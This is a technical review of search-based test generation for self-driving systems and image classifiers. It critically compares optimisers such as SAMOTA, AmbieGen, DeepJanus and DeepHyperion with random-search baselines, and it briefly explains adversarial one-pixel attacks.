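A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, so its regions are boxes. The only box that contains a whole diagonal strip across a square is the square itself, although many small boxes could cover the strip. Failure regions in pedestrian tests may well be diagonal, because a near miss depends on the car and the pedestrian reaching the same place at the same time.

Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, therefore replaced the tree with a *support vector machine*. This model looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between failing and passing tests. A kernel function lets the boundary curve. The one they used measures the similarity of two tests *a* and *b* as:

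*K*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−*γ* · |*a* − *b*|²)

The similarity is 1 for identical tests and approaches 0 as tests become more different. A higher *γ* makes it fall faster, so each known result affects only predictions for similar tests. A second setting, *C*, controls how heavily the model penalises tests on the wrong side of the boundary. NSGA-II-SVM tunes both settings on existing results, which takes computing time but no simulations.

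NSGA-II-SVM first runs NSGA-II with a population of 20 and trains the model on every test so far. It then draws random points from the whole search space and keeps those that the model predicts will fail, until it has 30 to simulate. If the predicted failure region took up 3.6% of the space, this would take about 830 draws but only 30 simulations. Because this step is filtered random search, its tests spread evenly over the predicted region. NSGA-II-SVM then ranks failing tests ahead of passing ones and uses the best 20 as the next starting population. This ranking would keep the failing test D from the earlier example, which plain NSGA-II drops in favour of passing tests on the front.

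Sorokin and Kerscher tested the method on the automated valet parking system, with the same three inputs and nearly the same ranges as in the coverage study. Over ten runs, NSGA-II-SVM found an average of 93 distinct failures, NSGA-II-DT 69 and random search 28. To count distinct failures, they divided the range of fitness values that qualify as failures into a grid, with 50 steps per fitness function, and counted the occupied cells. This count measures variety in fitness values rather than inputs, so the result is compatible with the later finding that random search covers this system's failing inputs better than plain NSGA-II.

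Sorokin and Kerscher did not include plain NSGA-II in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain over random search came from the support vector machine. They also warn that the support vector machine may give less guidance when few inputs fail. It cannot learn a boundary between passing and failing inputs until it has examples of both, and under the strict oracle of the coverage study, 20 random tests would have an 8% chance of containing a failure.

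### Six requirements in two hours

The best evidence that surrogates can beat random search comes from a study that ran far fewer simulations. In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They varied the road, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and other conditions. Pylot had to meet six requirements: stay in the centre of its lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, obey traffic rules, and reach its destination in time. They scored each test generator by the share of these requirements that its tests made Pylot violate at least once.

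Each scenario took five to ten minutes to simulate, so a two-hour budget allowed about 12 to 24 simulations. With 20 random draws, random search finds a violation that covers 5% of the search space in 64% of runs, and one that covers 1% in only 18%. An optimiser therefore had far more room to improve on random search here than in the parking study.

The researchers' method, SAMOTA, treats each requirement as a separate goal and alternates between two kinds of search. In the *global search*, it trains three kinds of model on all the simulated tests and combines their predictions. If *k* models have training errors *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, the weight of model *i* is:

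*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sub>*j*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub>) / ((*k* − 1) · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sub>*j*</sub>)

If three models have errors of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a test, the combined prediction is 0.45. The uncertainty is the largest gap between any two predictions, here 0.6.

An evolutionary search then runs on these predictions alone. For each requirement that no test has violated yet, SAMOTA simulates two tests: the one predicted to come closest to a violation and the one whose prediction is most uncertain. The second test may well pass, but its result improves the models where they disagree most. NSGA-II-SM uses uncertainty only to decide whether it can skip a simulation.

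The *local search* takes the best 20% of the simulated tests for each remaining requirement and groups those that are close together. It trains a small model for each group, searches near that group and simulates the test with the best predicted result. In a separate experiment, training one model per group worked better than training a single local model on all the best tests, for all three kinds of model tested.

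SAMOTA drops a requirement from the search once a test crosses that requirement's violation threshold. The tester chooses these thresholds as part of the set-up. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) reran SAMOTA using the scores of a randomly generated test in place of the original thresholds.

Over 20 runs, SAMOTA violated significantly more requirements than random search, with an effect size of 0.81 even when it started without any earlier results. Two optimisers without surrogates, MOSA and FITEST, did not significantly beat random search, with effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.52. MOSA was originally designed to cover the branches of conventional programs. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST.

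Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of generations each algorithm completed. In two hours, MOSA and FITEST completed only about five, while SAMOTA completed more than 800, nearly all of them using predictions from learned models. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with much longer time budgets.

Unlike the 2016 study, this one includes training time in the comparison, because the version that started from nothing had to build its models within the two hours. That version was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes. By 80 minutes it had caught up with a second version that began with 587 simulated tests. Running those tests would have taken about 49 hours, even at five minutes each.

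SAMOTA's score does not measure coverage, however. The method stops looking for collisions with pedestrians once it finds one, so it is suited to finding which requirements can fail, but not how many ways each one can fail.

### More failures, further apart

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, did measure the spread of failures, and their optimiser did better on that too. They tested the Baidu Apollo driving system in the SVL simulator, with a pedestrian crossing from the right. The inputs included the pedestrian's path, the speeds, the weather, the time of day and the colours of people and vehicles, all rescaled to between −1 and 1.

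The genetic algorithm used no learned model and no crossover. It picked good tests, mutated 95% of them and minimised a single score:

total distance between the car and others − length of the journey − 1,000 × number of accidents

With a limit of 200 simulations, the genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions as random search. The average distance from a failing test to the other failing tests ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic algorithm and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random search.

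A higher average distance between failures does not show that the genetic algorithm covered the failure region better, because the average also increases when failures gather at opposite edges of the region. If random search draws its tests uniformly, its failures are a uniform sample of the region. Apart from sampling error, another generator can then exceed their average distance only by placing more of its failures far apart.

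Some of the extra distance may also come from inputs that had no effect. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of the objects around it, so Apollo did not have to recognise the pedestrian in an image. The colour of a jacket or the time of day could not affect whether it detected the pedestrian, yet both count towards the distance between two tests. Selection does not favour particular values of such inputs, so repeated mutation can spread them out without producing a different kind of collision.

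Many of the failures did not recur when the researchers repeated the same test, because Apollo does not always behave the same way. The researchers report averages, but not the number of repeated runs or a statistical test. The doubling in failures is plausible for one scenario, but the evidence for greater diversity is weak.

### Were the comparisons fair?

A win over random search is easier to interpret if both methods ran the same number of simulations. It is evidence about coverage only if the researchers measured how the failing inputs were spread.

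| Study | Compared with random search? | Same number of simulations? | Spread of failing inputs measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Roughly, without the 1,000 for training | No |
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2018 | No | Does not apply | Only by counting distinct tests |
| Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024 | Yes | 1,000 for random search, at least 1,000 for the others | No |
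| Ul Haq and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Same running time, number not reported | No |
| Ebadi and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Same budget, limit of 200 | Yes, by average distance |

SAMOTA probably didn't win by running more simulations, since training and searching the models used up part of its two hours. In the 2024 study, the guided methods may have run somewhat more than 1,000 tests before the final count of failures, but a small excess could not explain the difference between 93 distinct failures and 28. The 2016 result depends most on whether the training simulations are counted, because they far outnumber those in the search.

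None of the five studies measured how much of the failure region each method reached. In 2023, Nejati and colleagues called on researchers to reconsider how they evaluate surrogate-assisted testing and to run large experiments on several systems and simulators instead of one.

More recent results on driving systems are mixed. *SimFusion* (2026) needed less time per confirmed failure than the surrogate-based method it was compared with, so a learned surrogate is not always the most efficient way to save simulation time. The genetic algorithm in *Dynasto* (2026) did not find significantly more varied failures than random search.

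## Lane keeping: generating roads that a car cannot follow

Pedestrian tests vary a few numbers, such as speeds and starting positions, while lane-keeping tests vary the shape of a whole road. A simulator builds the generated road, the driving system steers a car along it, and the test fails if too much of the car leaves its lane. Only the road changes between tests, since the weather is always clear and there is no other traffic. Several research groups have run their generators on the same simulator, BeamNG.tech, under the rules of a regular competition. One 2021 entrant generated its roads at random.

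### Turning numbers into a road

The simulator needs a long list of points along the road. Moving these points one by one would mostly produce kinks, so generators work with a shorter description:

- *Control points.* The generator places a few points on the map, and a formula draws a smooth curve through them. In an example from Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, nine points define a road. The curve passes through only the middle seven, because each piece of it also needs a point on either side.
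- *Segments.* AmbieGen, a generator introduced by Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems*, joins straight pieces of 5 to 50 metres with left or right turns of 5 to 85 degrees.
- *Curvature.* A generator called Frenetic lists how sharply the road bends at successive points.

The way a road is described determines what a small change does to it. Moving one control point changes only the nearby stretch, but changing an early turn from 30 to 60 degrees rotates the rest of the road, perhaps off the map, though the later bends keep their shape.

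Some lists of numbers do not produce a usable road. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) gives the main rules. The road must start and end at different points, fit on a square map with 200-metre sides, never cross itself and have no bends so sharp that they force the car into the opposite lane. An invalid road does not count as a failure.

These rules change how well random search does. Suppose three in four random roads are invalid, and one in 200 of all random roads is valid and makes the car fail. Then one in 50 valid roads makes the car fail. If random search discards invalid roads before simulating them, it needs 50 simulations on average to find a failure, instead of 200.

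Random search also depends on how roads are described. Drawing control points uniformly and drawing turning angles uniformly give different mixtures of gentle and winding roads, so two random generators can make the same car fail at different rates. AmbieGen can choose its first roads with a Markov chain, in which the type of each segment depends on the one before. The probabilities are chosen to make an entirely straight road unlikely, so these random roads already reflect some of the tester's knowledge about which roads are hard.

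### Distance from the lane centre

The usual fitness function is the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. Moghadam and colleagues subtract this distance from half the lane's width, so lower values indicate more dangerous driving. On a lane four metres wide, a car that drifts up to 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5.

The oracle uses a different quantity, the share of the car's area that is outside the lane. If the car is two metres wide and parallel to the lane, 85% of it is outside when its centre is 0.7 metres past the edge, and 95% when its centre is 0.9 metres past. The 2021 competition used both thresholds. Other studies are far stricter. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) requires 85% of the car to stay inside the lane, although it also gives the tolerance as 30% outside. Under the 85% rule,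 the same car would fail with its centre 0.7 metres inside the edge. Failure counts from studies with such different thresholds are not comparable.

The choice of threshold can also decide a comparison with random search in advance. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses a simplified driving model in which the car fails if it strays more than 4.40 from the road. The researchers chose this number to make failures hard to find at random. Fewer than 20% of 50 random searches found a failure within 300 tests, which implies that fewer than about one in 1,300 random tests fail. Beating random search on this problem is a demanding test of an optimiser, but it is weak evidence of how often random search falls short on problems that have not been made harder for it.

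Two features of the fitness function make the search harder. First, it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so an optimiser that finds one bend the car can't take can keep that bend, vary the rest of the road and count each variant as another failure. Second, fitness rises as sharper bends push the car further out, but only until the bends are too sharp to be valid. AmbieGen gives every invalid road a fitness of zero, the same as a road on which the car never leaves the centre, so its best roads may differ only slightly from roads that score zero.

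### A random generator in the 2021 competition

The International Workshop on Search-Based Software Testing (SBST) held a competition for road generators in 2021. The organisers used two set-ups:

| | Longer set-up | Shorter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Speed limit | None | 70 km/h |
| Share of the car outside the lane for a failure | 95% | 85% |
| Runs per generator | 5 | 10 |

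They compared the number of failures, the diversity of the failures, and the number and share of valid roads. To measure diversity, they took the stretch of road from 30 metres before each failure to 30 metres after it, measured how much it differed from the most different stretch among the other failures, and averaged these differences.

Frenetic combined a genetic algorithm with a rule that promotes varied roads. GABExploit and GABExplore both evolved Bézier curves, another kind of smooth curve defined by control points, and GABExplore restarted from new random roads after each failure. Moghadam's team entered Deeper, which used NSGA-II. Humeniuk's team entered the fifth tool, Swat, which they describe as the version of their approach based on a random generator.

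Moghadam and colleagues later compared the entrants' runs in pairs. The table gives Swat's effect size against each rival, where values above 0.5 favour Swat.

| Swat against | Longer set-up | Shorter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic | 0 | 0 |
| GABExploit | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GABExplore | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Deeper with NSGA-II | 0.70 | 0.66 |

By number of failures, the random generator therefore came third of five in both set-ups. It found more than the optimisers GABExplore and NSGA-II, though the differences were not statistically significant. All three did poorly in the shorter set-up, where Swat and GABExplore found at most one failure in about 70% of their runs. GABExploit was erratic, finding more than 100 failures in some of the longer runs and none in another.

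### Optimisers with a prepared first population

In their 2022 study, Moghadam and colleagues added four optimisers to Deeper: a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm and two *evolution strategies*. Each used the distance from the lane centre as its only fitness function. An evolution strategy picks parents regardless of fitness and uses fitness only to choose the survivors. The "plus" version chooses 70 survivors from 70 parents and 30 offspring, while the "comma" version chooses all 70 from 100 offspring, so even the best parent is discarded after one generation.

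Crossover had little effect because valid roads resembled one another, so combining two of them usually produced a near-copy or an invalid road. The researchers therefore relied mainly on mutation, setting its rate to 0.7 and the crossover rate to 0.3.

In the longer set-up, the plus strategy found more failures than every other generator in every pairing of runs, and at least twice as many as the best competition entrant. It did not have this lead in the shorter set-up, where the swarm and the genetic algorithm did about as well as Frenetic and GABExploit. All four new optimisers beat Swat in at least 96% of pairings in both set-ups. They simulated about as many valid roads as Swat, so their advantage came from which roads they chose.

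The optimisers also had a better start than Swat. Ordinary random roads had not been an effective starting point when a failure required nearly the whole car to leave the lane. The researchers prepared a pool of roads for the first population and took 90% of it from an improved random generator, which also varied the sharpness of bends and the length of segments. The other 10% came from an earlier five-hour run of NSGA-II, which did not count towards the budget, and contained only roads on which more than half the car had left the lane. The study did not simulate roads from this pool without evolution, which would have shown how much the optimisers added.

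The researchers also took the rival generators' results from the competition instead of running those generators again. Because the budget was set in hours, a faster computer could run more tests. In the longer set-up, five runs per generator were too few for any result to pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest possible *p*-value was 0.0079, but correcting for the 36 pairs among nine generators requires a *p*-value below 0.0014.

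In the longer set-up, the failures from Swat's random roads were more diverse than those of each of the four new optimisers in all 20 pairings. Swat had far fewer failures, even though having more tends to raise the diversity score by making it more likely that each failure has another very different from it. The parking study had the same pattern. But Frenetic beat Swat on both number of failures and diversity in every pairing, so an optimiser with a rule that promotes variety can do better on both. Swat found too few failures in the shorter set-up to allow a comparison.

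### AmbieGen and its random baseline

After Swat, Humeniuk's team added evolutionary search and called the result AmbieGen. It uses NSGA-II with two fitness functions, which measure how far the car strays from the lane centre and how much a road differs from its parent. To run fewer full simulations, AmbieGen calculates the car's distance from the centre with a surrogate model, a simplified car that follows a few equations of motion and a standard steering rule. Testing 100,000 roads on this model took about 23 minutes, whereas the full simulator can take minutes for a single road.

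The model is crude. In the data used to tune it, the largest gap between its path and the simulated car's path averaged about 14 metres. But it can still guide the search, because it only has to rank roads by difficulty.

On the simplified car, NSGA-II clearly beat random search. Over 30 runs of 100,000 roads each, the greatest distance from the lane centre averaged 17 for NSGA-II and 9 for random search. The researchers report a Cliff's delta of 0.886, which is equivalent to an *Â*<sub>12</sub> of 0.94, the effect size used here (Cliff's delta is 2*Â*<sub>12</sub> − 1). A genetic algorithm without the second fitness function, which rewards difference, reached 16, so adding that function did not make the roads easier. It also made the best roads more diverse.

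The researchers then ran each method for two hours in the full simulator, under the rules of the shorter 2021 set-up. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| | NSGA-II | Frenetic | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads proposed | 150 | 190 | 87 |
| Valid roads | 138 | 136 | 65 |
| Failures | 14 | 14 | 8 or 9 |
| Failures per 100 valid roads | 10 | 10 | 12 or 14 |

The 2022 study reports 8 failures for random search, while *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023), a later description of the tool, reports 9. With either count, random roads had at least as high a failure rate as evolved ones. Random search found fewer failures in total because it simulated less than half as many valid roads.

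This difference comes from how the researchers set up the baseline. In each round, both methods tried about 5,100 roads on the simplified car. NSGA-II then proposed its whole Pareto front, about seven roads, while random search proposed only its best road. Random search had to try about 440,000 roads to propose 87, while NSGA-II tried about 110,000 to propose 150. If each trial took equally long, random search spent around 100 of its 120 minutes choosing roads, and NSGA-II about 25. Random search could have proposed its best seven roads from each round, which would still have been the top 0.14% of those it tried. The comparison therefore doesn't show that NSGA-II found more failures than a well-designed random baseline would have.

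The simplified car may have mattered more than evolutionary search. The researchers also ran NSGA-II on the full simulator without the simplified car, and judging by the effect sizes, this version found fewer failures than random search with the simplified car. In this version, NSGA-II produced only four new roads per generation and had time for few generations.

AmbieGen outperformed random search by more when the system under test was a robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. In two hours, NSGA-II found 9 failures and random search found 2. The paper does not report how many rooms each method passed to the simulator, so an imbalance in that number may have contributed here too.

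The evidence on diversity is inconsistent. In the 2023 paper by Humeniuk's team that Sorokin and colleagues cite, random search did better. In the 2022 road experiment, the failures found by NSGA-II and random search hardly differed in diversity (*p* = 0.912, effect size about 0.5). But that experiment used only the random roads that ranked highest with the simplified car, which may have removed much of their natural variety. Swat's results are better evidence that random roads can produce more varied failures.

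Humeniuk's team later built RIGAA, a tool that combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025), RIGAA trains such a program to guide the creation of the first population, and this improved the discovery of failures for both robots and lane keeping. Like the prepared roads in Deeper, this gives the search a better start. A fair test of the evolutionary search would compare RIGAA with roads generated directly by the trained program, and would count the training time.

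### Later competitions

*AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) reports that AmbieGen won the 2022 competition. Each generator had one hour to create roads and two hours to simulate them, and the organisers ran it ten times on each of two driving systems. They scored generators on efficiency, effectiveness and the diversity of failures, according to *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022), which describes a competing generator based on neural networks. The organisers now used a feature map to measure diversity.

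| AmbieGen's results in 2022 | BeamNG.AI | DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 70 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Share of the car outside the lane for a failure | 85% | 10% |
| Average number of failures | 90.4 | 15.3 |
| Diversity score | 0.585 | 0.231 |
| Share of valid roads | 97% | 97% |

The 90 failures on BeamNG.AI are more than six times the 14 that AmbieGen found in its developers' two-hour experiment, at the same speed limit and threshold. The separate hour for creating roads may explain part of the increase, but failure counts from one edition still cannot serve as a baseline for another. AmbieGen's developers report only their own scores and mention no random entrant, so its win is not evidence that it outperforms random search.

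DAVE-2, one of the two driving systems, is a neural network that predicts the steering angle from camera images. Sources disagree about whether the other, BeamNG.AI, also steers with a neural network. The 2022 competition paper describes it as a planner that knows the shape of the whole road in advance and calculates a path along it. Moghadam and colleagues say that it also contains a steering network, and Humeniuk's longer study describes it as steering from camera images. If the competition paper is right, the comparisons with random search on BeamNG.AI tested a conventional planner, and the results may not carry over to a network that can misread an image.

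The competition continued after the workshop changed its name to SBFT (Search-Based and Fuzz Testing). *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites the reports on the 2023 and 2024 editions. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) describes a separate track for self-driving cars at ICST, a software testing conference, in 2025.

### Roads that fail only sometimes

A simulator may give different results for the same road. A slight delay can change which image the driving system receives next. Steering depends on these images and also affects later ones, so a small difference can grow into a large one. When Ebadi's team repeated its tests, many collisions did not recur.

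Such failures favour the generator that runs more tests. If every valid road in the AmbieGen experiment had a 5% chance of failing by accident, NSGA-II's 138 valid roads would produce about seven accidental failures and random search's 65 about three. That gap of three or four failures would be more than half of the difference between the two methods.

Random variation between runs can also misdirect an optimiser that searches on the full simulator. If the car usually drifts one metre on a certain road but once drifts three, an elitist algorithm records the three metres and keeps the road as a parent, usually without running it again. The search then tests variations of an ordinary road. AmbieGen avoids this during its search because its simplified car has no random element, but the final simulations can still vary.

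Testers can deal with this by rerunning the simulation on each failing road and reporting how often it fails. Rerunning 14 failures five times each would take 70 simulations, about half of NSGA-II's original 138. Requiring a road to fail every time would be too strict, since a road that fails half the time would pass at least one of three reruns seven times out of eight. Neither Moghadam's nor Humeniuk's team reports how often its failing roads failed again.

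Repeating a test does not help if the simulator is wrong. Biagiola and colleagues ran the same roads in BeamNG and in a second simulator, from the online school Udacity, and counted a failure only when the two agreed. They compared the results with a third simulation, modelled on a real one-sixteenth-scale electric car. The two simulators together predicted failures in the third simulation better than either did alone. A generator that runs on one simulator can therefore find roads that cause failures only because of that simulator's errors, and an optimiser will keep producing such roads if they score well.

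## Image classifiers: boundaries, feature maps and invalid inputs

A lane-keeping test takes minutes, but an image classifier labels an image in milliseconds. DeepJanus ran on a digit classifier for 4,000 generations with a population of 100, producing about 400,000 new tests. At ten seconds each, as in the parking simulation, they would take 46 days. With so many tests, failures are easy to collect, but it is harder to tell whether they are real. A generated 5 can turn into a 6 or a meaningless squiggle, and a person usually has to check. The tester therefore needs a manageable number of distinct failures, with images that people can still read.

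### Pairs on either side of a boundary

A classifier's *decision boundary* separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. Riccio and Tonella designed DeepJanus to find pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of this boundary, one classified correctly and one not. A misclassified image is more likely to be readable if it closely resembles a correctly classified one.

DeepJanus takes its starting digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. As in the digit coverage experiment, each mutation moves one point of the curves that represent the strokes. Each pair begins as a digit and a mutated copy of it.

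NSGA-II then optimises two fitness functions. Let *c* be the confidence difference from the digit coverage experiment, which is negative for a misclassified image. For a pair of images *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the functions are:

*f*<sub>1</sub> = *s* − *k* · *d*(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>), to be maximised

*f*<sub>2</sub> = *c*(*m*<sub>1</sub>) · *c*(*m*<sub>2</sub>) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise, to be minimised

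Here *s* is the novelty reward (the distance to the nearest archived pair), *d* is the distance between the two images, and *k* is a weight, set to 0.1 for digits.

Suppose the two images have *c* values of 0.6 and 0.2, so *f*<sub>2</sub> is 0.12. If a mutation lowers the second value to −0.1, the pair straddles the boundary and *f*<sub>2</sub> drops to −1. Lowering the value further to −0.9 leaves *f*<sub>2</sub> at −1, so a more extreme misclassification is not rewarded. From then on, only *f*<sub>1</sub> can improve, either because the two images become more alike or because the pair moves away from archived pairs. If both images are misclassified, the product is positive again, and *f*<sub>2</sub> rewards moving the pair back towards the boundary.

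Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of the same network, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. They showed people 90 misclassified images from each. People recognised the intended digit in 82 of the weaker network's images and 69 of the better network's, and they were less sure of their answers for the better network. The better network may not have made a mistake on the other 21 images. Only one person judged each image, so these counts are rough.

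Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which uses the network's internal values to choose small changes to the pixels, but included no random baseline. They measured the average distance from the misclassified images to a reference digit in a computer font. Over ten runs, DeepJanus's average was 10.6 for the better network and 10.3 for the weaker one, a small but statistically significant difference. DLFuzz's averages were 9.9 and 10.0, which did not distinguish the networks. Riccio and Tonella also take DeepJanus's larger distances as evidence that it explored the boundary more thoroughly. But images can all be far from a reference digit and still be close to one another, so this measure does not establish good coverage.

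### Keeping the best test in every cell

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses *illumination search*, which looks for the test most likely to cause a failure within each kind of input, rather than across all inputs. Each kind is a cell in a feature map, such as digits that are both thin and strongly tilted.

To choose the features, three of the researchers rated 630 digits by eye and compared their ratings with candidate measurements. The best measurement of discontinuity (gaps between strokes) had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.67 for boldness, measured by the number of light pixels, and 0.43 for rotation. The researchers dropped smoothness because its correlation was only 0.05.

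The search works as follows:

1. Place an initial set of digits on the map, keeping the one closest to failure in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its digit.
3. Test the new digit and find its cell.
4. Keep the new digit if that cell is empty or holds a digit further from failure.

Suppose one cell holds a thin, upright 5 with a confidence difference of 0.3. A new digit in the same cell with a difference of 0.1 replaces it. A digit with a difference of 0.8 survives if it lands in an empty cell, even though the network classifies it easily. Fitness doesn't affect which cell supplies the next parent, so this digit can become a parent and lead to failures in a new part of the map, whereas NSGA-II might soon discard it.

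Over 30 runs of one hour each, DeepHyperion produced failures in more than 100 cells of every digit map. The average total number of failures, including those in the same cell, was:

| Method | Failures in one hour |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

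DeepJanus's total is implausibly low for a program that generates about 100 images per generation. It probably includes only the failures in the final archive, which excludes near-copies. In her later thesis, Zohdinasab also counted the failures that DeepJanus generated but did not return. Even with these included, an improved DeepHyperion found failures in more cells than DeepJanus on all three digit maps.

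The counting method mattered more on the driving maps. The 2021 study compared the two tools on a map of the car's average lane position and the variation in its steering. DeepHyperion found failures in about 53 cells and DeepJanus in about five. The thesis included discarded failures in its count, and there DeepJanus did about as well as the improved DeepHyperion on this map and on one of the two others.

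Neither comparison included random search, which could also have produced many failures, so a total of 7,292 is not evidence that guidance helped. In the digit coverage experiment, about a quarter of random stroke changes caused a confident misclassification. At ten milliseconds per test, an hour allows 360,000 tests, which at that rate would produce about 90,000 failures. That experiment used a different search space from DeepHyperion's, so the figure is not a prediction of what random search would find there.

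The closest comparison with unguided search is between two versions of DeepHyperion that pick parents differently. The original picks cells uniformly at random, while the improved version favours digits that have contributed more to exploring the map. It found failures in significantly more cells on five of the six digit and driving maps. Neither version is random search, because both keep the test closest to failure in each cell.

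DeepHyperion also estimates the probability of failure in each cell as the share of tests generated there that failed. A cell counts as high-risk if this share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. With a 95% interval, eight failures in eight tests would be enough, but seven in seven would not. These shares can overstate the risk, because the search generates new digits from those already closest to failure. To estimate how often thin, tilted digits fail in general, a tester would need to sample them without using fitness to guide the selection.

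### Aiming at a chosen cell

A feature map may have few tests in a region that turns out to matter once the system is in use. DeepAtash, another tool from Zohdinasab's thesis, searches for failures in a cell the tester chooses. Its three fitness functions measure how far an input is from the target cell, how close it is to being misclassified and how far it is from failures already in the archive.

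If the target cell covers boldness from 2 to 6 and discontinuity from 6 to 8, a digit with boldness 8 and discontinuity 3 is one cell away in boldness and two in discontinuity, so its distance is 3.

DeepAtash produced an average of 16 failures in the target cell in one hour, compared with 1.4 for the improved DeepHyperion. On a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive, the averages were 19.5 and 1.7. But DeepHyperion was at a disadvantage, because it had to spread its tests over the whole map and because Zohdinasab had chosen targets that it had left empty or covered less than average in earlier runs.

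She left out random generation, arguing that it produces few or no tests in the target. That is plausible for a small cell, but a result of zero would still have been informative. A tester could also generate random digits, discard those outside the target before running the classifier, and test the rest.

NSGA-II, the more complex optimiser, did not always do better than a genetic algorithm that minimised only the distance to the target. For digits, NSGA-II averaged 16 failures in the target cell when it used all three fitness functions and measured novelty between compressed versions of the images, while the simpler algorithm averaged 17. NSGA-II was better on the film reviews and found more digit failures if neighbouring cells also counted.

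Zohdinasab then used half of DeepAtash's failures to retrain the classifiers and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on these held-out failures rose from zero to at least 97%, and accuracy on the original test data did not fall. The two halves came from the same searches, so the held-out images may have closely resembled the training ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence that retraining would fix failures found by another method.

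### Why random pixels are a weak rival

A digit image in MNIST has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, point out that a randomly sampled image has an exceedingly small chance of being a recognisable 2. A digit classifier still assigns a digit to static. If a poorly designed oracle marks every label other than 5 as a failure, and the classifier spreads its labels evenly over the ten digits, 90% of these meaningless tests are recorded as failures.

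Adding a little random noise to a real digit keeps it readable but rarely changes the label. Suppose the confidence difference changes roughly linearly for small changes to the image, and let **w** be its gradient, the list of how strongly each of *n* pixels affects it. A change of size *ε* in the most damaging direction lowers the confidence difference by *ε*|**w**|. In a random direction, the typical effect is only:

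*ε*|**w**| / √*n*

Random noise has to be about √*n* times as strong as a guided change to have the same typical effect on the confidence difference, where *n* is the number of variables being changed. That is 28 times for an image with 784 pixels but only 1.7 times for three stroke variables, so guided search has a much smaller advantage with the stroke variables. About half of random changes also move the confidence difference the wrong way.

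An optimiser can therefore beat random pixel noise simply because it uses a better description of the image. To isolate the effect of guidance, an experiment should have both methods vary the same strokes, as the digit coverage experiment did. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compared four generators on classifiers of different sizes, but none of the four was a random baseline.

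Attackers may still want to change pixels directly, because small changes are hard for people to notice. *Adversarial images* are images altered to fool a network, and *differential evolution* is one way to find them without access to the network's internal values. For each candidate, it takes three others, **a**, **b** and **c**, and combines them:

**v** = **a** + *F* · (**b** − **c**)

*F* sets the step size. In the usual version, the algorithm mixes **v** with the current candidate and keeps the result only if it has better fitness. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike.

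In a *one-pixel attack* on a colour image, a candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. If three candidates have horizontal positions of 12, 20 and 14, and *F* is 0.5, the new horizontal position is 12 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 15. A fair random baseline would draw all five numbers uniformly instead of adding noise to the whole image.

When tests run this quickly, brute force can be a practical alternative to an optimiser. An image 32 pixels square has 1,024 positions. Trying eight extreme colours at each, with red, green and blue either fully on or off, takes 8,192 tests, or about eight seconds at a millisecond per test. An optimiser is more useful if the attack changes five pixels at once, because there are then about nine trillion possible sets of positions.

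### Searching the latent space of a generative model

Curves can describe digits, but nobody has a comparably simple description of a dog or a pizza. Kang and colleagues therefore used a neural network to learn one. Their method, SINVAD, uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, its *latent vector*, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Training pushes the latent vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so most vectors drawn from that distribution should decode to plausible images.

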